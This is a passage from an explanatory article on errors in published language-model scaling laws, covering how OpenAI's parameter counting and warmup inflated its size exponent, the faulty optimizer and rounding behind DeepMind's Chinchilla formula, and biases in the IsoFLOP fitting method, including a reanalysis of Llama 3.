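The researchers chose the settings using runs of 20 tokens per parameter, DeepMind's own ratio, which might have favored models trained at that ratio and so biased the result toward it. They think this is unlikely, because the untuned settings had already favored small models trained on a lot of text. Those models got enough updates even with large batches, so further tuning would have helped them less. An analysis of the tuning runs also suggested that perfect settings for every ratio would change little, but this was an estimate, and the researchers didn't redo the full experiment with separate settings for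 each ratio.

They also trained one 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, three times their largest budget. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend from the tuned runs, while the trends from the untuned experiments extrapolated poorly.

### Which errors produced the published 0.73

The exponent of 0.835 corresponds to the 0.88 that OpenAI found before adjusting for batch size. To imitate the adjusted result, Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but brought back the long warmup and again left the output layer uncounted, which raised the exponent from 0.497 to 0.717.

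Those two errors therefore account for nearly all of the gap between the published OpenAI and DeepMind exponents. OpenAI's batch-size correction seems to have worked. Tuning the optimizer lowers the exponent by about the same amount whether the other two errors are present (0.835 to 0.717) or absent (0.602 to 0.497), so it matters little that Porian and colleagues did this last.

The errors also nearly cancelled on a graph of lowest loss against compute. The long warmup and oversized batches each raised the loss at the smallest budgets by as much as 0.5, while omitting the output layer from the compute count made those runs appear to use less compute than they did. As a result, the curve from the original setup almost coincides with the fully corrected one, although the models that produced them differ greatly in size. Porian and colleagues say the close match may be a coincidence. Anyone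 who checked only OpenAI's curve of loss against compute would have found little wrong.

DeepMind was partly right if by "schedule" it meant warmup as well as decay, because the warmup did turn out to matter. Porian and colleagues think DeepMind meant the decay, since its supporting experiment varied only that part and later researchers interpreted the claim the same way.

Hoffmann and colleagues' other criticism, that OpenAI had relied on small models, was much closer to the truth. In a large model, the output layer and a fixed warmup take up smaller shares of the arithmetic and the run, respectively, and poor settings do less damage. DeepMind's larger models would therefore have protected its results from all three problems, including the ones it hadn't identified.

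### The same error derived from Chinchilla's formula

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce of Microsoft Research and Song of MIT assumed that DeepMind's formula was right and asked what exponent OpenAI would have found by applying its own counting method to small models.

They needed a relation between total parameters, N, and the parameters that OpenAI counted, n. Suppose that models keep the same proportions as they grow, so that the number of layers rises with the width. Each layer's parameters grow as the square of the width, so n grows as the cube. The token table grows only in proportion to the width, and therefore as the cube root of n:

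N = n + ωn^(1/3).

Fitting the sizes of DeepMind's models gave ω = 47,491. With that value, the embedding table holds half of the model's parameters when n is about 10 million, and more than half when n is smaller.

Pearce and Song put this into the loss formula, replaced compute with OpenAI's version of it, 6nD, and solved for the best n. For very small models, N is almost entirely the table and grows as n^(1/3), so the model-size penalty shrinks as n^(-α/3) instead of n^(-α). Replacing α with α/3 in the usual expression for the size exponent gives

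β/(α/3 + β) = 0.76

with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, compared with 0.51 for very large models.

Between those extremes, the relation isn't a power law at all. Their equation gives these slopes at particular sizes:

| Parameters counted by OpenAI's method | Local size exponent |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 0.96 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 10 billion | 0.52 |

The exponent peaks in the middle because the effect of n on total size changes as models grow. A 1% increase in n adds only about a third of a percent to the total in a tiny model, but nearly 1% in a large one. In the range where this effect is strengthening, adding parameters becomes more worthwhile as models grow, and the best size rises especially fast.

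Fitting one straight line to such a curve gives some average of these slopes. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range, from 790 counted parameters to 1.58 billion, and applied the fixed-size method. They got a slope of 0.78 with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones.

They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on a collection of books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding tables gave 0.74 for the same models.

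They also tested DeepMind's explanation on these tiny models. One cosine schedule per model, which they took to be OpenAI's approach, gave an exponent of 0.46. Six schedules of different lengths, as in DeepMind's approach, gave 0.49, and so did no decay at all. If DeepMind's explanation were right, moving from OpenAI's schedules to DeepMind's would have lowered the exponent, but if anything it rose.

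The way parameters were counted also helps explain why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed about how fast loss falls as compute grows. Before adjusting for batch size, OpenAI found that loss falls as C^-0.057, where C is compute, while DeepMind's formula gives C^-0.178. According to Pearce and Song, OpenAI's figure was lower because OpenAI left some parameters out of its count, used small models and didn't include a term for the loss that no model can remove. They recommend that researchers include that term and report total parameters and total compute.

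### How much the counting explains

The two papers agree that leaving out the output layer inflated OpenAI's exponent, that learning-rate decay isn't needed to reproduce DeepMind's, and that small models need well-chosen learning rates. They disagree about how much the counting error explains.

Pearce and Song calculated that the difference in how the labs counted parameters is enough alone to turn DeepMind's exponent into OpenAI's published one, which would leave no gap for the warmup to explain. But in the larger experiment, the exponent was still about 0.70 after the researchers counted the output layer, and it fell to 0.60 only after they shortened the warmup.

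The experiment is probably the better guide to what happened at OpenAI. It used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's training runs and roughly matched OpenAI's scale. Pearce and Song's simulation also applies DeepMind's formula to models about a hundred times smaller than any DeepMind trained, and it assumes that those models trained well, but OpenAI's smallest models trained badly because they were still in warmup. And because they overlooked the warmup, Pearce and Song's account doesn't reproduce the raw exponent of 0.88.

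The exact shares may not mean much, since both errors distort the results of the same small models and their effects overlap. Porian and colleagues have released their data, so it should be possible to narrow the dispute without training new models, by leaving the output layer out of the count for the tuned runs and fitting the exponent again. Pearce and Song's account predicts a value of at least 0.7, while a value closer to 0.6 would suggest that the warmup caused more of the error.

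### Whether data quality explains the gap

The training text is another possible cause. If DeepSeek's researchers were right that better text favors larger models, OpenAI might have found a higher exponent than DeepMind because it trained on Reddit-selected pages rather than DeepMind's mix. Pearce and Song call this explanation incomplete.

Under identical setups, the exponents for OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb never differed by more than 0.03, so the choice of dataset could explain only a small part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. The difference that remained after all the corrections is in the direction expected from DeepSeek's argument, but it is about a tenth of that gap.

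The same text gave 0.864 with OpenAI's setup and 0.518 with the corrected one, so OpenAI's choice of text can't have been the main problem. Text quality may still matter in other cases, since both collections are English web text and a heavily filtered or synthetic one might behave differently.

### A former OpenAI researcher's account

Diogo Almeida revived the schedule explanation in mid-2026 in a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, wrote that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. The fullest retelling is a Chinese news article, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, with a headline about OpenAI's downfall and a trillion in wasted computing.

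According to 新智元, OpenAI trained every model on the same roughly 130 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to nearly zero by the end. Progress flattened because the learning rate was so low, but it looked as though the models had learned all they could and more text would not help. OpenAI's statement that the learning-rate schedule hardly mattered was correct for runs of that fixed length, but not for the unlimited data that the scaling law was meant to describe. Almeida admits missing the problem at the time because the learning-rate curve looked like a deliberate choice.

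The article should be read with caution because it also reports that French models learn grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay written in response, traced that claim to a reader's comment under Almeida's post. Both the article and the essay report that Almeida worked on optimization at OpenAI and missed the error. According to the essay, Almeida also asks in the post for a corrective note on the 2020 paper.

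Almeida's firsthand account is useful evidence of how natural the setup looked inside OpenAI, but as an explanation of the exponent it has the same problem as DeepMind's. The flattening it describes happens near the end of a 131-billion-token run, and the compute-optimal models stopped long before that. Even at 10^20 FLOPs, near the top of OpenAI's range, a model following OpenAI's rule would have stopped after only about 19 billion tokens, with the learning rate still at about 95% of its peak.

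The flattening may well have persuaded people at OpenAI that more text was pointless. That would be a separate mistake from the error in the fitted exponent, and the 2024 experiments didn't test it.

The shared schedule did have a fault, but it was in the warmup at the start of the run, not the decay at the end. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* also objects to blaming decay, noting that it is the one popular explanation the experiments rejected. The paper argues that any team in the conditions of 2020 would have drawn the same biased curve. That goes a little far, since a team in 2020 could have counted the output layer or shortened the warmup.

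"Bug" is a fair word if it means a mistake in the setup. OpenAI's paper described its counting method and its 3,000-update warmup, and Porian and colleagues got nearly the same wrong answer by following it, so the problem wasn't hidden in unpublished code. A corrective note of the kind Almeida wants would need to mention the counting method and the warmup, but could leave out the learning-rate decay.

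## The fitting error in the Chinchilla paper

DeepMind's rule was much closer to the truth than OpenAI's, but one of the three fits behind it, the parametric one, was wrong. This fit produced a formula for the loss at any combination of model size and amount of training text, and other researchers used it in their own calculations. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that the formula didn't match DeepMind's own training runs. A DeepMind author then explained that the fitting program had stopped too early, and the Epoch researchers added this explanation to a revised version of their paper in May.

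### Recovering the training runs from a figure

DeepMind hadn't published a table of its results, but the Chinchilla paper included a scatter plot with one point per run. A point's horizontal position showed the compute, its vertical position the number of parameters, and its color the loss. The number of tokens, D, can be calculated from the compute, C, and the number of parameters, N, since C ≈ 6ND.

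The plot was a vector graphic, a file that stores the coordinates of each point instead of a grid of pixels. The Epoch researchers wrote a program to read every point's position and color, and used the axis labels to convert positions into compute and parameter counts. The color scale had 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5, so each shade gave the loss to within about 0.01, or 0.015 at the high end.

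The replicators recovered 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs and dropped five that had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of those five had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute, and the replicators couldn't determine why. Keeping the five would have made the estimates less certain, but the size exponent was 0.512 with or without them.

They then fitted the same formula by the procedure that DeepMind had described:

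| DeepMind, 2022 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 | L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 |

The coefficient on the data term is five times larger in the refit, but its standard error is about 1,300, so that difference alone means little. Only the differences in E and β clearly exceed the uncertainty. The higher E means that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.82, so it would typically give the right token a probability of about 16% instead of 18%. The higher β means that loss falls faster as training text grows, so a model needs less text before enlarging it makes more sense than adding text.

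### The evidence against the published formula

The published formula fit the recovered runs badly. It missed their losses by about 0.05 on average, more than three times the largest error that reading losses from colors could cause. The refit came closer for 90% of the runs.

The parametric fit also called for far more text than DeepMind had used. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio chosen for Chinchilla. The conflict was visible in the original paper. For a model with 67 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues listed 1.7 trillion tokens under the IsoFLOP method (about 25 per parameter) and 4.1 trillion under the parametric method (about 61 per parameter).

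The Chinchilla paper suggested that its parametric method favored smaller models because its measure of error gave little weight to runs that fit poorly. The runs with the least compute fit worst, so the formula mostly followed the larger runs. The best model size also seemed to grow more slowly at large budgets, so a fit dominated by large runs would predict smaller models. This explanation was plausible, but when the Epoch researchers used the same measure of error on the recovered runs, the parametric method no longer disagreed with the paper's other methods.

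The strangest number was the interval for the size exponent, a. The middle 80% of DeepMind's refits supposedly fell between 0.454 and 0.455. Epoch's refit had a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval almost 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would take 2,500 times as many. Starting from 240 runs, that makes 600,000. (The April version of Epoch's paper multiplies 240 by 2,116, which is really about 508,000, but the point survives.)

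The interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, also doesn't contain DeepMind's own estimate, which is 0.457 when calculated from the exponents before rounding. And it conflicts with the interval for b, the matching exponent for data. The two exponents must add up to 1, so the interval for b should have been 0.545 to 0.546, but DeepMind gave 0.542 to 0.543.

### An optimizer that stopped too early

In April, the Epoch researchers didn't know what had gone wrong. They said DeepMind might have plotted its data incorrectly, in which case Epoch's reconstruction would be wrong too. They also considered whether DeepMind had included losses from partway through each run, which could have supplied hundreds of thousands of data points. They thought this unlikely because Hoffmann and colleagues had written that they used only final losses.

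Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, explained the faulty fit on Twitter. DeepMind had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which caused the optimizer to stop before it reached the best constants.

The optimizer is a search program that starts from a guess at the five constants, scores how badly the resulting formula misses the observed losses, and adjusts the constants to lower that score. DeepMind tried 4,500 starting guesses and kept the best result.

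The score for each run depends on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. If the difference r is smaller than 0.001, the run adds r²/2 to the score. If it is larger, the run adds

0.001 × (|r| − 0.0005),

which keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. A run that the formula misses by 1% therefore adds only about 0.0000095. If the formula missed 240 runs by that much, the total would be 0.0023, but the average would still be 0.0000095.

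The total and the average reach their minimum at the same point, because the average is the total divided by the number of runs. But the search stops when the score's improvement or slope falls below a fixed default threshold. Averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement and slope 400 times smaller, so the search stops while it is still some distance from the minimum. Trying thousands of starting points doesn't solve this, because the same thresholds apply to every search.

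Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. If the search hardly moves during each refit, the estimates stay close together however much the sampled data differ.

When the Epoch researchers deliberately made the same mistake with their recovered data, they got DeepMind's published result. This is good evidence for Borgeaud's explanation and for the accuracy of the reconstruction, since badly recovered data would probably not have produced the same wrong constants.

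Researchers still commonly average the errors and leave the optimizer at its default settings. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested a standard fit like this on four collections of training runs, including the Chinchilla runs. They developed a slower search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one by ruling out ranges of constants that can't beat the best fit found so far. The standard fits scored 2% to 180% above the minimum.

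These gaps are less than 0.00001 in absolute terms, but the choice of fit can matter a lot when researchers extrapolate. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other formulas that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Part of that difference comes from poor optimization, and part would remain even with a perfect search because the data don't determine the constants well enough.

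Czech and colleagues consider occasional optimizer failures arguably the most serious practical risk in fitting scaling laws, because researchers typically run a scaling-law study only once and have no other result to compare a bad one with.

### Rounding the exponents

The second problem was that DeepMind rounded the constants in its printed formula. The paper's source files give β as 0.2849, but the text gives 0.28.

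That looks harmless, but β is an exponent on a very large number. For 10^11 tokens,

D^0.2849 / D^0.28 = (10^11)^0.0049 = 10^0.0539 ≈ 1.13,

so rounding makes D^β about 12% too small and the data penalty about 13% too large. The penalty rises from 0.302 to 0.342. The difference of 0.04 is close to the average error of 0.05 that the Epoch researchers had found.

In the revised paper, Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that rounding caused most of the poor fit, although the unrounded constants still fit significantly worse than their own. The next table separates the effect of rounding from the remaining error. For each formula, it gives the predicted loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens and the best split of Gopher's compute budget between parameters and tokens.

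| Formula | Predicted loss | Best size for Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, as printed | 2.58 | 32 billion | 93 |
| DeepMind, before rounding | 2.53 | about 40 billion | about 60 |
| Epoch's refit | 2.53 | 72 billion | 18 |

For the small model, restoring the lost digits removes nearly all of the error. It doesn't fix the recommended split, which was wrong mainly because the optimizer stopped early. The unrounded constants also reproduce DeepMind's optimal size of 40 billion parameters for this budget, so the team must have used them in its own calculations. Anyone who copied the formula from the paper got a less accurate version with rounded constants.

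The table also shows why 70 tokens per parameter is only a rough figure for DeepMind's faulty fit. When a is below 0.5, the best ratio rises with compute. With the unrounded constants, the ratio is about 60 at Gopher's compute budget and reaches 70 at about seven times that budget.

Epoch's first version had a similar problem. Its main formula used exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 with coefficients of 514.0 and 2115.2, while a table in the same paper listed coefficients of 482.01 and 2085.43. For the small model above, the main formula predicts 2.51 instead of 2.53. Epoch's online summary gives the exponents to four decimal places.

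### What the refit left standing

Correcting the formula strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion. The three methods had given size exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The third, from the parametric method, became 0.51 after the correction. All three support increasing model size and training text at about the same rate. The parametric method's original estimate was the furthest from OpenAI's 0.73, so correcting it didn't support OpenAI's rule.

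In the refit, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. If DeepMind had relied on its own parametric fit alone, it would have trained a model little more than half the best size and wasted some of its compute.

The corrected interval gives less guidance for much larger training runs. At 10^26 FLOPs, about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's original interval was too narrow to reflect this uncertainty.

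### Checks on Epoch's reconstruction

Eleven days after Epoch's paper appeared, Derek Jones (2024) reported an error in it in the blog post *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*. Jones had read the coordinates from the original PDF without converting it first. Jones's compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The vertical axis had no tick marks, so the Epoch researchers had estimated the center of each label, and Jones concluded that their estimates were inaccurate.

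Jones's argument relied on the axis being logarithmic, which would make the distance from 10 billion to 100 billion 2.513 times the distance from 40 billion to 100 billion. Epoch's coordinates gave 2.483. But Jones had assumed that a dashed line on the plot was at exactly 40 billion. Besiroglu replied that it was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and Jones then used a neighboring plot to place it at 39.554 billion.

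That largely undoes the correction. With the line at 39.554 billion, the expected ratio is 2.483, the same as Epoch's. Jones's post still lists constants refitted on the assumption of 40 billion, but Epoch's spacing seems to have been right, apart from an error of about 1% in one reference point. Even Jones's refit changed the constants little. β stayed at 0.37, α fell from 0.35 to 0.33, and A fell from 482 to 370, a change smaller than its standard error.

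DeepMind's own list of model sizes raised a larger doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 models from the layer counts and other dimensions DeepMind had listed. The standard calculation gave sizes that differed from every published one, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. When they counted five blocks of parameters instead of four in each layer's attention mechanism, which compares tokens with one another, they reproduced 44 of the 50 published sizes. They couldn't tell which sizes DeepMind had used in its fits, so they ran Epoch's code with all three sets of sizes. The constants hardly changed, and the best ratio stayed at around 20 tokens per parameter.

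They also deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would break the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor shifted the best ratio but left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed the results more because it affected small models most. With changes of up to 40 million parameters, about the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio no longer stayed constant as compute grew. OpenAI made roughly this kind of error when it omitted the output layer.

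In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), Sun and Xiao of Johns Hopkins University extracted data from the Chinchilla paper's vector graphics with an automatic tool. They used a different plot from Epoch's, with loss on an axis, so they didn't need to infer loss from colors. They recovered 115 runs and got a size exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. These were still DeepMind's experiments, so the agreement with Epoch isn't new evidence about how models scale. But it rules out the objection that imprecise reading of the figure had widened Epoch's interval.

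Sun and Xiao offered another explanation for DeepMind's narrow interval. They could reproduce it by using a common shortcut: starting each refit from the constants already fitted to all the data instead of searching from scratch.

This probably complements Borgeaud's account. Starting each refit from the earlier answer shouldn't matter much if the search continues to the new minimum, but if it stops too soon, the refit will end almost where it began. The explanation that Besiroglu and colleagues attribute to DeepMind mentions only early stopping, so it isn't clear whether the team also used this shortcut.

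### Work that relied on the faulty formula

Besiroglu and colleagues warned that many results based on DeepMind's constants might need revision, including some of Epoch's. Corrêa and colleagues had used the constants to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model, and Faiz and colleagues had used them to weigh the carbon footprint of training against the loss. Sardana and colleagues had relied on them in the first version of their study of serving costs, which included no training runs, but later fitted the formula to their own models.

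The formula was especially useful for studying models smaller than the compute-optimal size, because DeepMind's other two methods don't cover them. The blog post *Go smol or go home* had used it to calculate how much extra training such models need. The blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with Epoch's constants. The table compares its results with those from DeepMind's printed exponents. Each figure is the training compute needed to match a compute-optimal model's loss, as a multiple of that model's compute.

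| Size relative to the compute-optimal model | DeepMind's printed exponents | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 15.4 |

After the correction, it still makes sense to train a somewhat smaller model for longer, but not a much smaller one. Halving the size requires only slightly more compute than the faulty formula suggested. The correction also raises the minimum size, below which no amount of text can make up for the missing parameters, from about 10% of the compute-optimal size to about 15%.

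Another well-known blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications* by nostalgebraist, used the constants to argue that developers might run out of training text. DeepMind's printed formula gives Gopher a data penalty of 0.251 and a size penalty of 0.052, while the refit gives 0.132 and 0.050. Lack of text was still Gopher's main weakness, but the faulty formula made the data penalty look almost twice as large as it was.

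The effect on long-range forecasts could be much larger. Epoch had used DeepMind's constants to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. Such an estimate depends on the compute needed to bring the loss close to its minimum, E. The printed formula requires about 6 × 10^32 FLOPs to get within 0.01 of E, while the refit requires about 3 × 10^30, almost 200 times less. Both numbers are so far beyond any training run that neither deserves much confidence, but a forecast based on the printed constants would have differed from one based on the refit by that full factor.

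### Whether DeepMind corrected the paper

DeepMind acknowledged the mistake but doesn't seem to have corrected the paper. As of June 2026, the only version of the public preprint by Hoffmann and colleagues was the original, dated March 29, 2022. It contains the faulty formula, with β rounded to 0.28, and the interval of 0.454 to 0.455, with no note about either.

DeepMind doesn't seem to have released the data either. Sun and Xiao wrote in 2026 that the figure they decoded was the only public record of the runs behind it. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei cited Epoch's paper as their source for the Chinchilla runs, even though Frei works at Google DeepMind and Mlodozeniec was a student researcher there during their project.

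## Errors in the fitting methods labs still use

The corrections of 2024 dealt with OpenAI's experiments and DeepMind's parametric fit, but did not address the IsoFLOP method. In March 2026, Czech and colleagues at the Open Athena AI Foundation and the University of Michigan reported that this method gives a slightly wrong answer even with perfect data, and a worse one when researchers choose the range of model sizes badly. That error follows from algebra, but researchers also disagree about the loss formula and about which runs to fit, and the existing data often allow more than one answer to those questions.

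### Why the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place

The IsoFLOP method relies on parabolas, which are symmetric, but the real curve of loss against model size is usually steeper on one side.

To see why, let x be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size. At a fixed budget, DeepMind's formula becomes

L = E + P e^(−αx) + Q e^(βx),

where P and Q are the size and data penalties at the best size. At the best split, αP = βQ. Near the minimum, the curve is therefore approximately

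L ≈ L_min + (αP/2)(α + β)x² + (αP/6)(β² − α²)x³.

The squared term is a parabola. The cubed term, which disappears only if α and β are equal, makes the curve lopsided. When α is larger than β, loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large, and the best-fitting parabola reaches its minimum at too large a model size.

If researchers test 15 sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1/k to k times the best size, the error in the logarithm of the best size is about 0.11(α − β)(ln k)². Widening the range from k = 2 to k = 4 quadruples the error.

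Czech and colleagues simulated this with noise-free data at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs and extrapolated to 10^24. The table shows how far the IsoFLOP method underestimated the best number of tokens.

| Sizes tested, relative to the best | DeepMind's printed exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) | Very unequal exponents (α = 0.465, β = 0.155) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 to 2 times | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | 1.3% | 6.5% |
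| 1/8 to 8 times | 2.9% | 13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | 5.1% | 23.1% |

Real experiments usually fall in the middle two rows. With DeepMind's printed exponents and the third row's range, the method gives 3.92 trillion tokens instead of the correct 4.04 trillion.

The error formula doesn't contain compute, so the estimate is off by the same percentage at every budget. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the line of best size against compute up or down, so the slope, which is the size exponent, stays correct and the entire error is in the intercept. Czech and colleagues give the intercept error for DeepMind's exponents as 0.3% on the narrowest grid and 4.1% on the widest. The intercept is a logarithm, so the 4.1% corresponds to the 5.1% shortfall in tokens.

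This is a small problem for ordinary text models. The exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found after correcting DeepMind's faulty parametric fit are nearly equal, so by the formula above even the widest grid would be off by less than 2%. The exponents can differ much more in models that handle sound or images. In simulations based on two such models, the IsoFLOP method wasted 8% and 10% of a large training budget, although those simulations also included a badly placed range of sizes.

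### Sampling around the wrong size

Researchers have to choose which model sizes to train before they know the best one, so they usually center the range on an estimate from an earlier scaling law or a rule of thumb. If that estimate is off, the runs cover more of one side of the curve than the other. Fitting a parabola to those runs then shifts the estimated minimum toward the middle of the tested range, because the real curve has a different shape. If the curve were a true parabola, the uneven coverage wouldn't matter, since any stretch of a parabola is enough to reconstruct the rest.

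Czech and colleagues isolated this effect by setting α equal to β, which removes the lopsidedness. They centered every range on three times the best number of tokens and tested from 1/8 to 8 times that center. The method overestimated the best number of tokens by 2.6%. Because the ranges were off-center by the same factor at every budget, the exponent was again correct.

The fitted exponent is wrong when the range is off-center by an amount that changes with the budget. In another simulation, the range was centered on the best token count at the smallest budget, but its center drifted to three times the best count at the largest. This tilted the fitted line, so the error grew with extrapolation. When Czech and colleagues combined this drift with very unequal exponents, the error at 10^24 FLOPs reached almost 35%.

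Narrowing the range reduces the error from lopsidedness but increases the error from misplacement, because fewer of the runs fall near the true minimum. Researchers can also easily introduce a drift by accident. If they center each range using an old law with the wrong exponent, the ranges will drift by exactly the difference between the wrong exponent and the true one, and the old mistake can carry over into the new estimate.

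Czech and colleagues found signs of off-center and drifting ranges in the published curves from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. They judged this by eye and didn't try to measure how far the ranges in each study had drifted.

### The Llama 3 reanalysis

Meta used the IsoFLOP method to plan its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. It then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the largest test budget, and estimated that the best model for that budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens.

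Czech and colleagues recovered the individual runs from the vector graphics in Meta's paper, as Epoch AI had done with DeepMind's paper. Their IsoFLOP fit gave a data exponent of 0.5368, close to Meta's reported 0.537, so the recovered points are probably accurate. They then used the parametric method to fit DeepMind's loss formula to the same points.

At Meta's final budget, the IsoFLOP method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the parametric fit did. The parametric fit puts the best split at roughly 10 trillion tokens and 600 billion parameters, or about 17 tokens per parameter instead of about 40. By this estimate, a model with that split would have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, a saving of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, or four times the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

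Czech and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. They assumed that each Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its full speed. Under those assumptions, the cost looks to be about $2.8 million, twice their estimate. At $2 an hour, $1.4 million buys 700,000 chip-hours, and doing the arithmetic in that time would require the chips to run at nearly full speed on ordinary calculations.

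The 6.5% is also a disagreement between two fits to the same data, and nobody has trained a 600-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens to see which is right. Even if the parametric fit is right, the waste is small for such a large error in the split. One reason, which Meta's researchers had noticed, is that the curves flatten near their lowest point as compute grows.

The curve's lopsidedness can't explain the disagreement, since α and β are almost equal in the Llama 3 fit. When Czech and colleagues simulated data from that fit, with a narrow range of sizes that drifted off center, the IsoFLOP method wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The rest of the disagreement must come from something about the models Meta trained.

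To find the cause of the disagreement, the researchers removed suspect points in stages. They dropped runs that extended much further on one side of the minimum than on the other, along with a few outliers at the ends of the curves. They also dropped whole budgets at which the points didn't clearly form a valley. The IsoFLOP and parametric methods then gave nearly identical recommendations for Llama 3, and the estimated waste almost vanished. These two filters accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which is good evidence that badly placed runs caused the disagreement.

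The same cleaning worked less well on the runs recovered from the Chinchilla paper, where it cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. That is still almost twice the estimate for Llama 3 before any cleaning.

### A fit without parabolas

Czech and colleagues propose dropping the parabolas and fitting the loss formula directly, using a method that avoids the numerical problems behind DeepMind's faulty parametric fit.

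That problem comes from searching for five constants at once. Small changes in A or B barely affect the predictions, unlike small changes in α or β, so a search program can stop with α and β nearly settled and A and B still wrong. In one example, the fitting error curved about 350 billion times more sharply in the steepest direction than in the flattest.

But once α and β are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for every run, and the formula is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Ordinary least squares then gives the best E, A and B exactly. The program only has to search over α and β, and in the same example the ratio of 350 billion fell to 11. The search can also be more thorough, because 1,024 starting points allow 32 values each for α and β, but only four each for all five constants. Czech and colleagues call the method VPNLS, short for Variable Projection with Non-negative Least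 Squares, and say a simple version fits in about 70 lines of code.

They compared it with other methods on 9,216 simulated datasets with random noise, very unequal exponents and drifting ranges:

| Method | Largest error in the size exponent |
| --- | --- |
| IsoFLOP | 716% |
| Parametric, one random starting point | 296% |
| Parametric, many starting points, squared error | 74% |
| Parametric, as DeepMind described it | 44% |
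| VPNLS | 34% |

These worst cases are harsher than most real studies. Some of the datasets had only two compute budgets with four models each, and the noise ranged from the highest level the researchers saw in real experiments to about four times that. A gentler test used realistic noise, equal exponents and perfectly centered ranges, so that the IsoFLOP method had no bias. The method's exponent estimates still had about eight times the variance of the other two methods' estimates, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision.

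In typical cases, VPNLS was about as accurate as a careful parametric fit, so its main advantages are simplicity and a smaller chance of failure. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, its shortcut works for squared errors in the loss itself, but not for the logarithmic measure that DeepMind used and that remains standard. They report anecdotally that the logarithmic measure extrapolates better.

Researchers still use the IsoFLOP method. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), published seven months after the critique, applies it to an experimental design whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, and checks the result with a parametric fit. With parameters counted roughly as OpenAI counted them in 2020, the two methods gave size exponents of 0.748 and 0.745. Using both is an easy way to catch a bad parabola, but it can't catch a mistake that affects both fits,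 such as leaving layers out of the count.

### Whether model size and data act independently

Every simulation by Czech and colleagues assumed that DeepMind's loss formula was correct, which they list as a limitation. Because the formula adds the size and data penalties, it implies that giving a model a billion extra parameters lowers its loss by the same amount however much text it trains on.

Four researchers at Meta challenged this in August 2026. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed

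L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

If k is 1, this is DeepMind's formula. If k is below 1, extra parameters help more when there is more data. OpenAI's 2020 formula linked model size and data similarly, but with less freedom in the exponents.

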